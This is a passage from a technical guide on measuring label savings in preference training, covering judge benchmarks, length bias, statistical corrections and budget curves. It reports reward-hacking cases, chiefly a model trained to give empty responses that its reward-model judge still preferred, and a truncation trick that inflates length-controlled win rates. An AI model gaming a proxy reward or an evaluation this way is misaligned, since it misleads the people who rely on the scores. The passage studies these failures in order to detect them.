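For a budget curve with many policies, a fixed reference is still practical, but it should be about as good as the policies in the middle of the curve. One candidate is a policy trained on randomly selected pairs at a middle budget, with a seed not used in the comparison. If scores along the curve run from 0 to 2, win rates against the starting model run from 0.50 to 0.88, and the last step from 1.7 to 2.0 adds 3.5 points. Against a reference that scores 1, win rates run from 0.27 to 0.73, and the same step adds 6.3 points (own arithmetic). Don-Yehiya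 and colleagues found that a pilot with as few as ten prompts usually identifies the poor references.

### The benchmarks in use in 2026

Researchers who don't want to set up their own comparison use a public benchmark, which comes with prompts, a reference and a default judge. JudgeArena, published in August 2026, supports the main ones:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single-turn instructions | Reference is GPT-4 Turbo; reports raw and length-controlled win rates |
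| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 difficult prompts from users | Default reference is GPT-4-0314 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 difficult prompts and 250 for creative writing | Can adjust for style |
| m-Arena-Hard | About 500 per language | Machine translations of Arena-Hard into 23 languages |
| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn questions | Usually scores each response from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two |

Work on preference training still relies on the older versions. Qu and colleagues (October 2026) report results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses those two and Arena-Hard v0.1. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses Arena-Hard v2.0 and reports results separately for its two sets of prompts.

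A win rate on Arena-Hard should be reported with the benchmark version, the reference model and the judge, because the benchmark's name doesn't determine the whole procedure. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) keeps GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, as the reference for Arena-Hard v0.1 but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. Lushtaku and colleagues use their own instructions for the judge and warn that their absolute scores aren't comparable with the published leaderboards.

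### Length and style bias

Judges also tend to prefer longer responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo is also the reference model, so its baseline win rate is 50%. That fell to 22.9% with the concise instruction and rose to 64.3% with the detailed one. Some of this difference may reflect real quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But changing one sentence in the prompt moved the win rate by 41 points, which is more than almost any gain from preference training.

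To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\big(\Delta\ell/\text{sd}(\Delta\ell)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The first term is the general advantage of model $m$ over the reference $b$. In the second, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two responses, sd is its standard deviation across prompts, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length sways the judge in this comparison. The tanh function flattens out, so a response that is longer by one standard deviation contributes $0.76\phi$, and one that is longer by three contributes only about $\phi$. The third term accounts for some prompts being harder for the reference than others.

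After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each prompt and average the results. This corrected score estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. For example, if the other two terms sum to zero, $\phi$ is 1, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the probability is 0.68 with the length term and 0.50 without it.

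With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One version of GPT-4, whose responses were just over half as long as the reference's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. A DPO-trained Mistral model with unusually long responses fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

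Controlling for length can change which training method appears better. On Qwen3-8B, Qu and colleagues report a raw win rate of 14.5% for a method called CPO and 13.1% for DPO. After length control, the order reverses, with 16.5% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. They give no intervals for these scores, so either difference could be noise.

Length control estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which the policy wrote much more than the reference with prompts on which it didn't. One gap is that if a policy's responses are longer by nearly the same amount on every prompt, the regression can't separate the effect of length from general quality. Dubois and colleagues also add a penalty that keeps the length coefficient $\phi$ small, so in that case the regression would attribute most of the combined effect to quality.

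The penalty is meant to stop someone from raising a model's win rate by cutting its responses to a few characters except on prompts where the model does well. The trick works because the regression attributes the losses to length. The penalty reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Applying the trick to GPT-4's responses raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it.

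The method also treats all length as a distortion, even when the extra text helps. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tries to separate helpful length from distortion by dividing the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness, and "information mass", the amount of information in a response. To reduce the bias, it compares each response with a reference answer of similar length. It also found that response length influenced the apparent gains from DPO.

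Formatting can sway a judge as well. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* added response length and counts of headers, bold phrases and lists to a Bradley-Terry regression on human votes. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Because the votes came from people, replacing a model judge with human judges wouldn't remove the bias.

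Unlike AlpacaEval, Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. They caution that the analysis is observational. A model that writes out its reasoning may produce answers that are both longer and more often correct, and the regression would attribute part of that improvement to length.

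### When one strategy selects longer responses

Length bias can distort the comparison if it affects one arm more than the other, which can happen because some selection rules favor long responses. The entropy rule tends to select prompts that call for long answers, and the margin rule may have a similar bias because implicit DPO scores are also sums over tokens. A long response has more tokens on which the policy and its starting model can differ, so large margins may be more common in pairs with at least one long response.

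If the labeler also prefers longer responses, the chosen response in such a pair will often be the longer one. The active arm then learns to write longer responses sooner, and a judge with the same bias rewards it. Suppose both policies are better than the reference by 0.3 in substance and $\phi$ is 1. The active policy's responses are longer than the reference's by one standard deviation, and the random policy's by 0.3 standard deviations. The two policies are equally good once length is set aside, but their raw win rates are 74% and 64% (own arithmetic). On a budget curve, that gap would look as if the active method needed fewer labels.

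Length-controlled win rates should be about 57% for both policies in this example. They are worth reporting next to the raw win rates, along with the average length of each arm's responses at every budget and the average length of the pairs each strategy selected. If the active arm's advantage disappears after length control, it probably came from length. The advantage may still matter if users wanted longer answers, but the team should check that with users.

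An extra arm would test the explanation by selecting pairs at random but matching their lengths to those of the active arm's pairs. If it saves as many labels as the active arm, sorting the pairs by length would have worked as well as scoring them.

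## Checking that a higher win rate is an improvement

Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to give harmless answers, with the Beaver reward model as the labeler. At several points in one run, they looked at 16 of the model's responses:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | not given |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | not given |
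| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | not given |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 | above 0.70 |

By the end of training, the model gave empty responses to all 16 prompts. Beaver, which was also the judge, still preferred the trained model to its starting point more than 70% of the time.

### How an empty response can win

A reward model scores any text, including an empty response, so a blank wins 70% of comparisons if it outscores the starting model's response on 70% of the prompts. Oh and colleagues don't explain why Beaver scored blanks so highly. They chose it as a safety-specific labeler, and if it mainly penalizes harmful text, a blank contains nothing to penalize. Alternatively, Beaver may not have been trained on any empty responses, in which case its scores for them are more or less arbitrary.

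Online DPO can turn a small preference for empty responses into a collapse. Once the policy produces an empty response by chance and the labeler prefers it, the update makes empty responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. At step 200, the six responses that still had text averaged about 156 characters (own arithmetic), so the policy was switching to empty responses more than it was writing shorter answers. Training can't easily reverse this because when both responses in a pair are empty, their implicit scores are equal whatever the parameters are, and the DPO loss has no gradient.

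More labels from Beaver wouldn't have helped, and a more label-efficient method would only have reached the empty responses sooner.

### Over-optimization and distance

The Beaver run is a case of over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a proxy score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. In a label-saving study, this can happen for two reasons. The labeler's preferences may differ from those of the people who will use the model, as Beaver's presumably did. The scores learned from the labels may also differ from the labeler's preferences, because a limited number of choices can't determine those preferences exactly. Some responses then score well only because the proxy overrates them, and the model produces more of these the harder it is trained toward high scores.

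In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the second kind of error. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized responses against each proxy, and scored those responses with the gold model to measure the true reward.

They plotted true reward against the policy's distance from its starting model, measured by the KL divergence:

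$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Calculating the distance from the starting model involves sampling responses from the trained policy, taking the natural log of how many times likelier training made each one, and averaging over responses and prompts. The result is in nats. If the starting model gives an empty response once in 10,000 tries and the trained policy always gives one, the distance is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats.

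Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the true reward gained over the starting model followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000.

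Later work extended the formulas to DPO but found that true reward doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to GPT-4 win rates for DPO and similar methods. The formula fit well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Penalizing length during training didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

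*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that for a family of methods that apply a proxy when the model generates text, true reward has at most one peak or trough as the optimization gets stronger. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a case without any decline. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the top-scoring response does no harm. A team therefore can't assume that its policy will or won't get worse after some distance.

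### Why fewer labels can make it worse

A reward model fitted to fewer labels has larger errors, so the policy can exploit them more during training. Gao and colleagues found that more data gave higher true reward and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data didn't. These were GPT-3 models, and the threshold may be lower for newer ones.

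The formula shows how a distance that suits a large budget can be too far for a small one. The coefficients here are invented, with $\alpha = 1$ in both cases:

| Distance $d$ | KL in nats | True reward, many labels ($\beta = 0.2$) | True reward, few labels ($\beta = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | –0.80 |

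With many labels, the best distance is 2.5. A team that trains to that distance with few labels gets half the reward, and less than it would have got by stopping at 1.5. If it trains to a distance of 4, its model ends up worse than the one it started with. A team that tuned its settings with many labels and reused them with few might wrongly conclude that the shortage of labels was the only problem.

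Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gain. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from $M$ comparisons at a KL distance of $K$ can't exceed

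$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithm. After that, the labels are the limit and any further distance risks over-optimization.

If $p$ is 0.01, the logarithm is 8.3 with 200,000 labels and 6.0 with 20,000. The ceiling on the gain falls by only 15%, but the distance at which the number of labels becomes the limit falls by 2.3 nats (own arithmetic). An arm with a tenth of the labels should therefore stop earlier.

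The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. The experiments covered best-of-$n$ sampling and a way of reweighting stored responses, but did not include human labels or policy training.

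The theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their rewards. Random selection satisfies this, but active selection uses earlier labels to choose later pairs. Active selection might raise the ceiling, or it might leave the reward model inaccurate in regions with few labels. Aouad and colleagues leave this question to future work.

### Comparing two arms at the same distance

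Two selection strategies can move the policy by different distances even with the same number of labels and updates, because some pairs produce larger gradients than others. Their ranking can then depend on when training stops, even if selection makes no difference to what the policy learns. In that case, both arms follow the "many labels" column in the table above. When the random arm has moved a distance of 1.5 and the active arm 2.5, active selection leads 1.25 to 1.05. With more training, the random arm reaches 2.5 and the active arm 4, and random selection leads 1.25 to 0.80.

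Using the same KL penalty in both arms doesn't solve this, because the arms can still settle at different distances from the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier but didn't improve its true reward at a given distance.

It is better to save several checkpoints from each arm, measure how far each is from the reference model, and plot quality against that distance. Measuring the distance requires no labels, only responses from the trained policy and their probabilities under both models. If the two curves coincide, the strategy has changed how fast the policy moves away from the reference model, and a higher learning rate might do the same. If one arm's curve is higher at the same distance, that arm's policy has learned something more useful from its labels.

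Comparing arms by KL divergence only works when they share a training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. The comparison should work for random and active selection within one online system, but it may mislead when one arm trains online and the other offline.

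### Checks to run alongside the win rate

Counting empty responses is the easiest check, and a team can run it on every checkpoint. The count matters more than the average length. At step 200 of the Beaver run, responses averaged 58.6 characters, which could have been mistaken for brevity, although most of them were blank. The sample should be larger than 16. Finding no blanks among 16 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, while finding none among 500 puts it below 1% (own arithmetic).

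Length checks don't catch policies that write nonsense. When Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using DeBERTa, a weak reward model, one resulting policy answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election wasn't rigged. Someone should read a few dozen responses from each arm alongside their prompts.

Standard benchmarks can show whether the model has lost general abilities. Oh and colleagues averaged the change in accuracy over seven of them, including tests of science questions and common-sense reasoning. The clearest loss was in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for harmlessness with DeBERTa labels. With random selection, it won 97.9% of comparisons but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, with little variation between seeds.

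However, these tests are multiple-choice, and the software scores a model by which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability. The model never has to write anything, so one that answers every request with a blank could still score well. The set should include at least one test that requires a written answer, such as a math problem or a short program.

If the win rate keeps rising under the labeler but levels off or falls under a second judge from another model family, the gain may not be a real improvement. Oh and colleagues' win rates couldn't reveal this problem, because the labeler was also the judge. If the two judges disagree, or agree on a surprisingly large gain, people need to label a sample.

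### When active selection kept more capability

In several of Oh and colleagues' comparisons, the active arm did better on the benchmarks but had a lower win rate. The first five rows below are examples, and the last three show policies that collapsed. All figures are averages over three seeds.

| Task, labeler and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
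|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.855 | 0.785 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 2B | 0.685 | 0.651 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.979 | 0.967 | –5.33 | –2.07 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.925 | 0.720 | –1.56 | –0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma 2B | 0.549 | 0.759 | –9.55 | +0.06 |
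| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma 2B | 0.789 | 0.974 | –12.35 | –0.39 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.11 | –9.42 |

With GPT-5-mini as the labeler, neither active nor random selection reduced accuracy, so active selection had little loss to prevent. It improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points more than random selection did, but its win rate was 3 to 19 points lower. Few teams would accept that trade on Qwen3, where active selection gained an extra 0.23 points of accuracy but had a win rate of 0.664, compared with 0.851 for random selection.

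In the fourth row, active selection cut the accuracy loss by more than half and lowered the win rate by only about one point. This could be because the active arm's policies moved less from their starting point, which would probably have made them lose less accuracy and win slightly less often. If so, stopping the random arm a little earlier might have given the same result without any selection. Plotting win rate and accuracy against KL would help settle this.

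In the two Gemma rows near the bottom, active selection did better on both measures. Oh and colleagues write that this stabilizing effect "never translates into meaningful win-rate gains", but the average win rates in these rows are about 20 points higher with active selection. These averages include both normal and collapsed runs and vary a lot between seeds, so they reflect how often training collapsed more than how good a normal run was.

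In the last row, the opposite happened and the active arm collapsed. A strong reward model didn't prevent collapses. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the labeler, five of the six combinations of model and strategy lost between 9 and 11 points of accuracy on average. Active selection may make some collapses less likely, but these results don't show under what conditions.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

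Even if neither policy has collapsed, the judge will sometimes disagree with people. A team with human labels for some of the judged pairs can estimate how often this happens and correct the win rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let $\theta$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the trained model's response. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge agrees when people prefer the trained model, and $q_0$ the probability that it agrees when they prefer the reference. The judge's win rate $p$ contains the correct wins and the mistaken ones, and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

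$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge is right 85% of the time in both directions and the measured win rate is 0.60, the corrected win rate is $(0.60 + 0.85 - 1)/0.70 = 0.643$. The corrected value is further from 0.5 because mistakes equally common in both directions pull the measured win rate toward 0.5.

When the judge's two error rates differ, the raw win rate can be too high or too low. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ overstates any true win rate below 0.75 and understates any above it.

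Human labelers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these distort the estimated error rates and carry over into the correction. For preferences, it helps to define $\theta$ as the share of human votes rather than as true quality. Ordinary disagreement between people is then part of what the team is measuring, although careless votes still distort the result.

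### When the judge errs differently on each arm

Using one set of human labels to correct both arms looks economical, but it can make the comparison worse. Suppose people prefer both policies to the reference on exactly 60% of prompts. The active policy has learned a style that the judge likes, so the judge gives it more wins, both deserved and undeserved. If the team estimates the judge's error rates on the random arm and applies them to both, it gets these results (own arithmetic):

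| | Random arm | Active arm |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| $q_1$ and $q_0$ | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.95 and 0.75 |
| Judge's win rate | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Corrected with the random arm's error rates | 0.600 | 0.743 |
| Corrected with each arm's own error rates | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The judge's results show a ten-point advantage that doesn't exist. Correcting them with shared error rates increases it to more than 14 points, and only a correction that uses separate error rates removes it.

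Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared correction gave the wrong sign. Mistral Large judged whether two models had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its estimated accuracy was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's from the raw judgments and 33.0 points lower after the shared correction (95% interval: 19.4 to 49.3 points lower). These were judgments of correctness, but the same algebra applies to win rates.

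Fiedler recommends reporting $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the denominator of the correction, for each model. In the biology case, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Gemma's low value is a sign that the correction is unstable, and the difference is a sign that the two models shouldn't share one. But Fiedler also notes that similar values of $J$ don't make sharing safe. In the invented example above, $J$ is 0.70 for both arms, so $q_0$ and $q_1$ need to be reported separately. On math questions, where Fiedler's data showed no clear difference in $J$, the shared correction still turned a true gap of +0.3 points into –8.9.

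### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine human and judge verdicts that doesn't use error rates. It starts with the judge's win rate on all the test prompts, then adds the human win rate minus the judge's on the prompts that people also labeled. If the judge's win rate is 0.60 on 2,000 prompts, and on 200 of them the human win rate is 0.65 and the judge's is 0.61, the corrected win rate is $0.60 + (0.65 - 0.61) = 0.64$.

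A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human ones poorly. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that even plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For win-or-loss verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

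Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because prediction-powered inference can be biased if the true win rate among the human-labeled pairs differs from that in the test set. That could easily happen if a team reused human labels from an earlier checkpoint. In a label-saving test, the team can avoid this bias by drawing the prompts for human labeling at random from each arm's test set. Fiedler shows that if the team instead reuses one arm's labels for the other, PPI++ turns into the Rogan-Gladen formula, so it loses its advantage over Rogan-Gladen.

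The statistics also depend on the random draw. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume sampling doesn't depend on earlier preferences, although some newer versions relax this. A team can't use the standard formulas if it sends people only the pairs on which the judge seems unsure.

### When the correction costs too much precision

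A team that has collected human labels could report the human win rate without the judge. Whether the judge adds anything depends on its accuracy. The table assumes a true win rate of 0.60, 200 human labels, and enough judged prompts to make their sampling error negligible. It gives the standard error, or typical sampling error, of each estimate in percentage points, calculated from the formulas of Lee and Chen and their colleagues.

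| Judge's accuracy in both directions | Human labels only | Rogan-Gladen | Plain prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 3.5 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 85% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

When the judge is 85% accurate, the Rogan-Gladen correction is slightly less precise than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the correction is worthwhile. If the judge's error rates are equal, its accuracy must be at least 85.4% (own arithmetic), even when the true win rate is near 0.5. In this example, plain prediction-powered inference matches the precision of the human labels alone at about 76% accuracy. PPI++ is more precise than the human labels alone in every row, but the improvement is small at 68% accuracy.

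Many judges are closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a GPT-5.2 judge agreed with human votes on 68.34% of 5,360 comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The judges may have fallen short on Arena partly because voters disagreed with each other, which makes individual votes hard to predict.

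Human labels give a more precise estimate if people compare the two arms directly. Suppose the arms' true win rates against the reference are 0.56 and 0.60, and people would therefore prefer the active arm in about 54% of direct comparisons. With an 85% accurate judge and 200 human labels per arm, PPI++ estimates the four-point gap with a standard error of about 3.5 points, if the two arms' errors are independent. Using all 400 labels to compare the arms directly reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points (own arithmetic). The team can also use the same labels to measure any tendency of the judge to favor one arm, so it doesn't need a separate set for each arm.

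## Drawing the budget curve and reading the savings

To measure how many labels the leading arm saves, a team trains both arms at several label budgets and plots a budget curve for each, with win rate against the number of labels. The saving is the horizontal distance between the curves, which is how many more labels the other arm needs to reach the same win rate. Win rates at a single budget show only which arm is ahead at that budget.

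### Choosing the budgets

Budgets that double each time usually work better than evenly spaced ones. For six budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 labels, doubling gives 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. With even spacing, the second budget would be 7,200, which leaves a gap where the curve is often steepest.

A logarithmic horizontal axis spaces the doubling budgets evenly and gives a twofold saving the same width everywhere. On a linear axis, that saving is 1,000 labels wide if random selection needs 2,000 labels, and 16,000 wide if it needs 32,000. If one method always needs half as many labels as another, their curves are parallel on a logarithmic axis. If that factor grows with the budget, the curves move apart. Asghari and colleagues use a logarithmic axis because, they argue, a linear one hides the differences between methods. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the starting model's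 win rate has to appear as a horizontal line.

The random arm needs a wider range of budgets than the active arm. If the active arm stops at 8,000 labels, a team that wants to detect a fourfold saving has to run random selection up to 32,000. The team doesn't have to collect new labels for every point, because the earlier rounds of a 32,000-label run supply the smaller budgets. The extra work is training and evaluating a model at each budget.

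### Finished runs and mid-run checkpoints

Checkpoints saved from a single long run at 1,000 labels, 2,000 labels and so on can be worse than policies from runs planned for those smaller budgets. Many training schedules gradually lower the learning rate so that smaller updates later in training settle the parameters. If the rate falls linearly to zero over 32,000 labels, it is still at 94% of its starting value after 2,000. A run planned for 2,000 labels would have finished lowering the rate by then, and could also have made more passes over the same labels.

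Using mid-run checkpoints for the random arm and finished runs for the active arm can create a false saving. On Task A in the first section, random selection gains about 0.7 points each time the labels double, so a checkpoint that scores 0.7 points below a finished run with the same number of labels would look like a run with half as many. If both arms use mid-run checkpoints, the errors may partly cancel, but the curves still don't show what a team with a small budget would get.

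Muldrew and colleagues avoid the problem by going back to the starting model after every round and training it on all the labels collected so far. But because they fix the number of epochs, a model with more labels also gets more updates. With 50 passes in batches of 64, the movie-review model gets 100 updates at 128 labels and 600 at 768 (own arithmetic). Part of the rise in the curve may therefore come from longer training. To check, a team could train the smallest-budget model for more epochs and see whether it improves. Muldrew and colleagues also tried a version without resets, which made one update on each new batch, so every point on its curve is a mid-run checkpoint. Active selection again beat random selection in that version, with three seeds.

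In two-stage RLHF, such as the offline arm in the Google DeepMind study, a checkpoint from the policy stage can't represent a smaller label budget because the reward model was already trained on every label, so each budget on an offline curve needs its own reward model.

### The label-saving ratio in a published experiment

Let $N(q)$ be the smallest number of labels with which an arm reaches quality $q$. The label-saving ratio at that quality is

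$$\rho(q) = \frac{N_{\text{random}}(q)}{N_{\text{selected}}(q)}$$

Muldrew and colleagues report enough numbers to work this out. In one task, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters wrote positive continuations of movie reviews from their first 8 to 16 tokens. In the other, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarized Reddit posts. Each round, the margin rule scored response pairs for 4,000 randomly drawn review prompts or 2,048 randomly drawn Reddit posts, and GPT-4 labeled the 128 highest-scoring pairs. The combined strategy first used entropy to choose those prompts from a larger draw. The strategies therefore had many more candidate pairs than labels in each round, unlike in the study by Oh and colleagues, where the label budget was about as large as the prompt pool.

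The table gives average win rates over nine seeds, against the starting model on reviews and against human-written summaries on Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
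| Summaries | 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The strategies hardly differ at 128 labels, as expected for the margin rule, which has nothing to rank by in the first round. In later rounds, it found the confident mistakes it was designed to find. Among the pairs it selected, Muldrew and colleagues found many where the policy's implicit scores were much higher for the response that GPT-4 rejected. Random selection picked a fairly even mix.

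On reviews, random selection reaches 0.88 with 768 labels. The combined strategy has a win rate of 0.81 at 256 labels and 0.89 at 512, so 0.88 is seven-eighths of the way between them. Linear interpolation puts it at 256 + 224 = 480 labels. The ratio is 768 ÷ 480 = 1.6, which means a saving of 288 labels. The same calculation gives these ratios at other targets (own arithmetic):

| Task | Target win rate | Labels, random | Labels, margin | Ratio, margin | Labels, combined | Ratio, combined |
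|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.76 | 256 | 201 | 1.27 | 207 | 1.24 |
| Reviews | 0.84 | 512 | 358 | 1.43 | 352 | 1.45 |
| Reviews | 0.88 | 768 | 597 | 1.29 | 480 | 1.60 |
| Summaries | 0.55 | 256 | 224 | 1.14 | 256 | 1.00 |
| Summaries | 0.56 | 512 | 256 | 2.00 | 288 | 1.78 |

On summaries, the measured saving depends more on the choice of target than on the choice of strategy. The margin rule saves one label in eight at a target of 0.55 and half the labels at 0.56. Its curve is reasonably steep there, but random selection gains only one point between 256 and 512 labels, so random selection needs twice as many labels to reach the higher target. Even a target of 0.551 would raise the ratio from 1.14 to 1.75, because the random curve is flat between 256 and 384 labels. Standard errors on this task are mostly about one point, as large as the difference between the two targets, so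 these ratios are imprecise.

The ratio can also be misleading when a curve falls as well as rises. The entropy rule scores 0.57 on summaries at 256 labels and 0.56 at 384. By interpolation, it first reaches 0.56 at 235 labels, which gives a ratio of 2.18. This is the highest ratio of the three strategies, even though the margin rule's final score is two points higher. A single lucky measurement at 256 labels could explain the high ratio. Fitting a smooth rising curve to all of an arm's points makes the ratio depend less on any one of them.

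Because the result depends so much on the target, a team should choose the target before seeing the curves. It could use the quality its product needs or the win rate of its current pipeline. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of active learning for wildlife recordings and images, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) ask researchers to state and justify their target.

Seven of the studies in that review compare active learning with random sampling and report the percentage of labels saved. The average is 64% and the highest is 89%. A 64% saving means random sampling needs 2.8 times as many labels, and an 89% saving means it needs 9.1 times as many (own arithmetic). Percentages make large savings hard to tell apart, since 90% is a tenfold reduction and 99% is a hundredfold reduction. McEwen and colleagues also warn about savings of more than 99% on collections of camera-trap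 images that contain many near-duplicates. There, a small random sample may do almost as well as the full set, so a saving measured against labeling everything is weak evidence about the selection strategy.

### When the baseline never reaches the target

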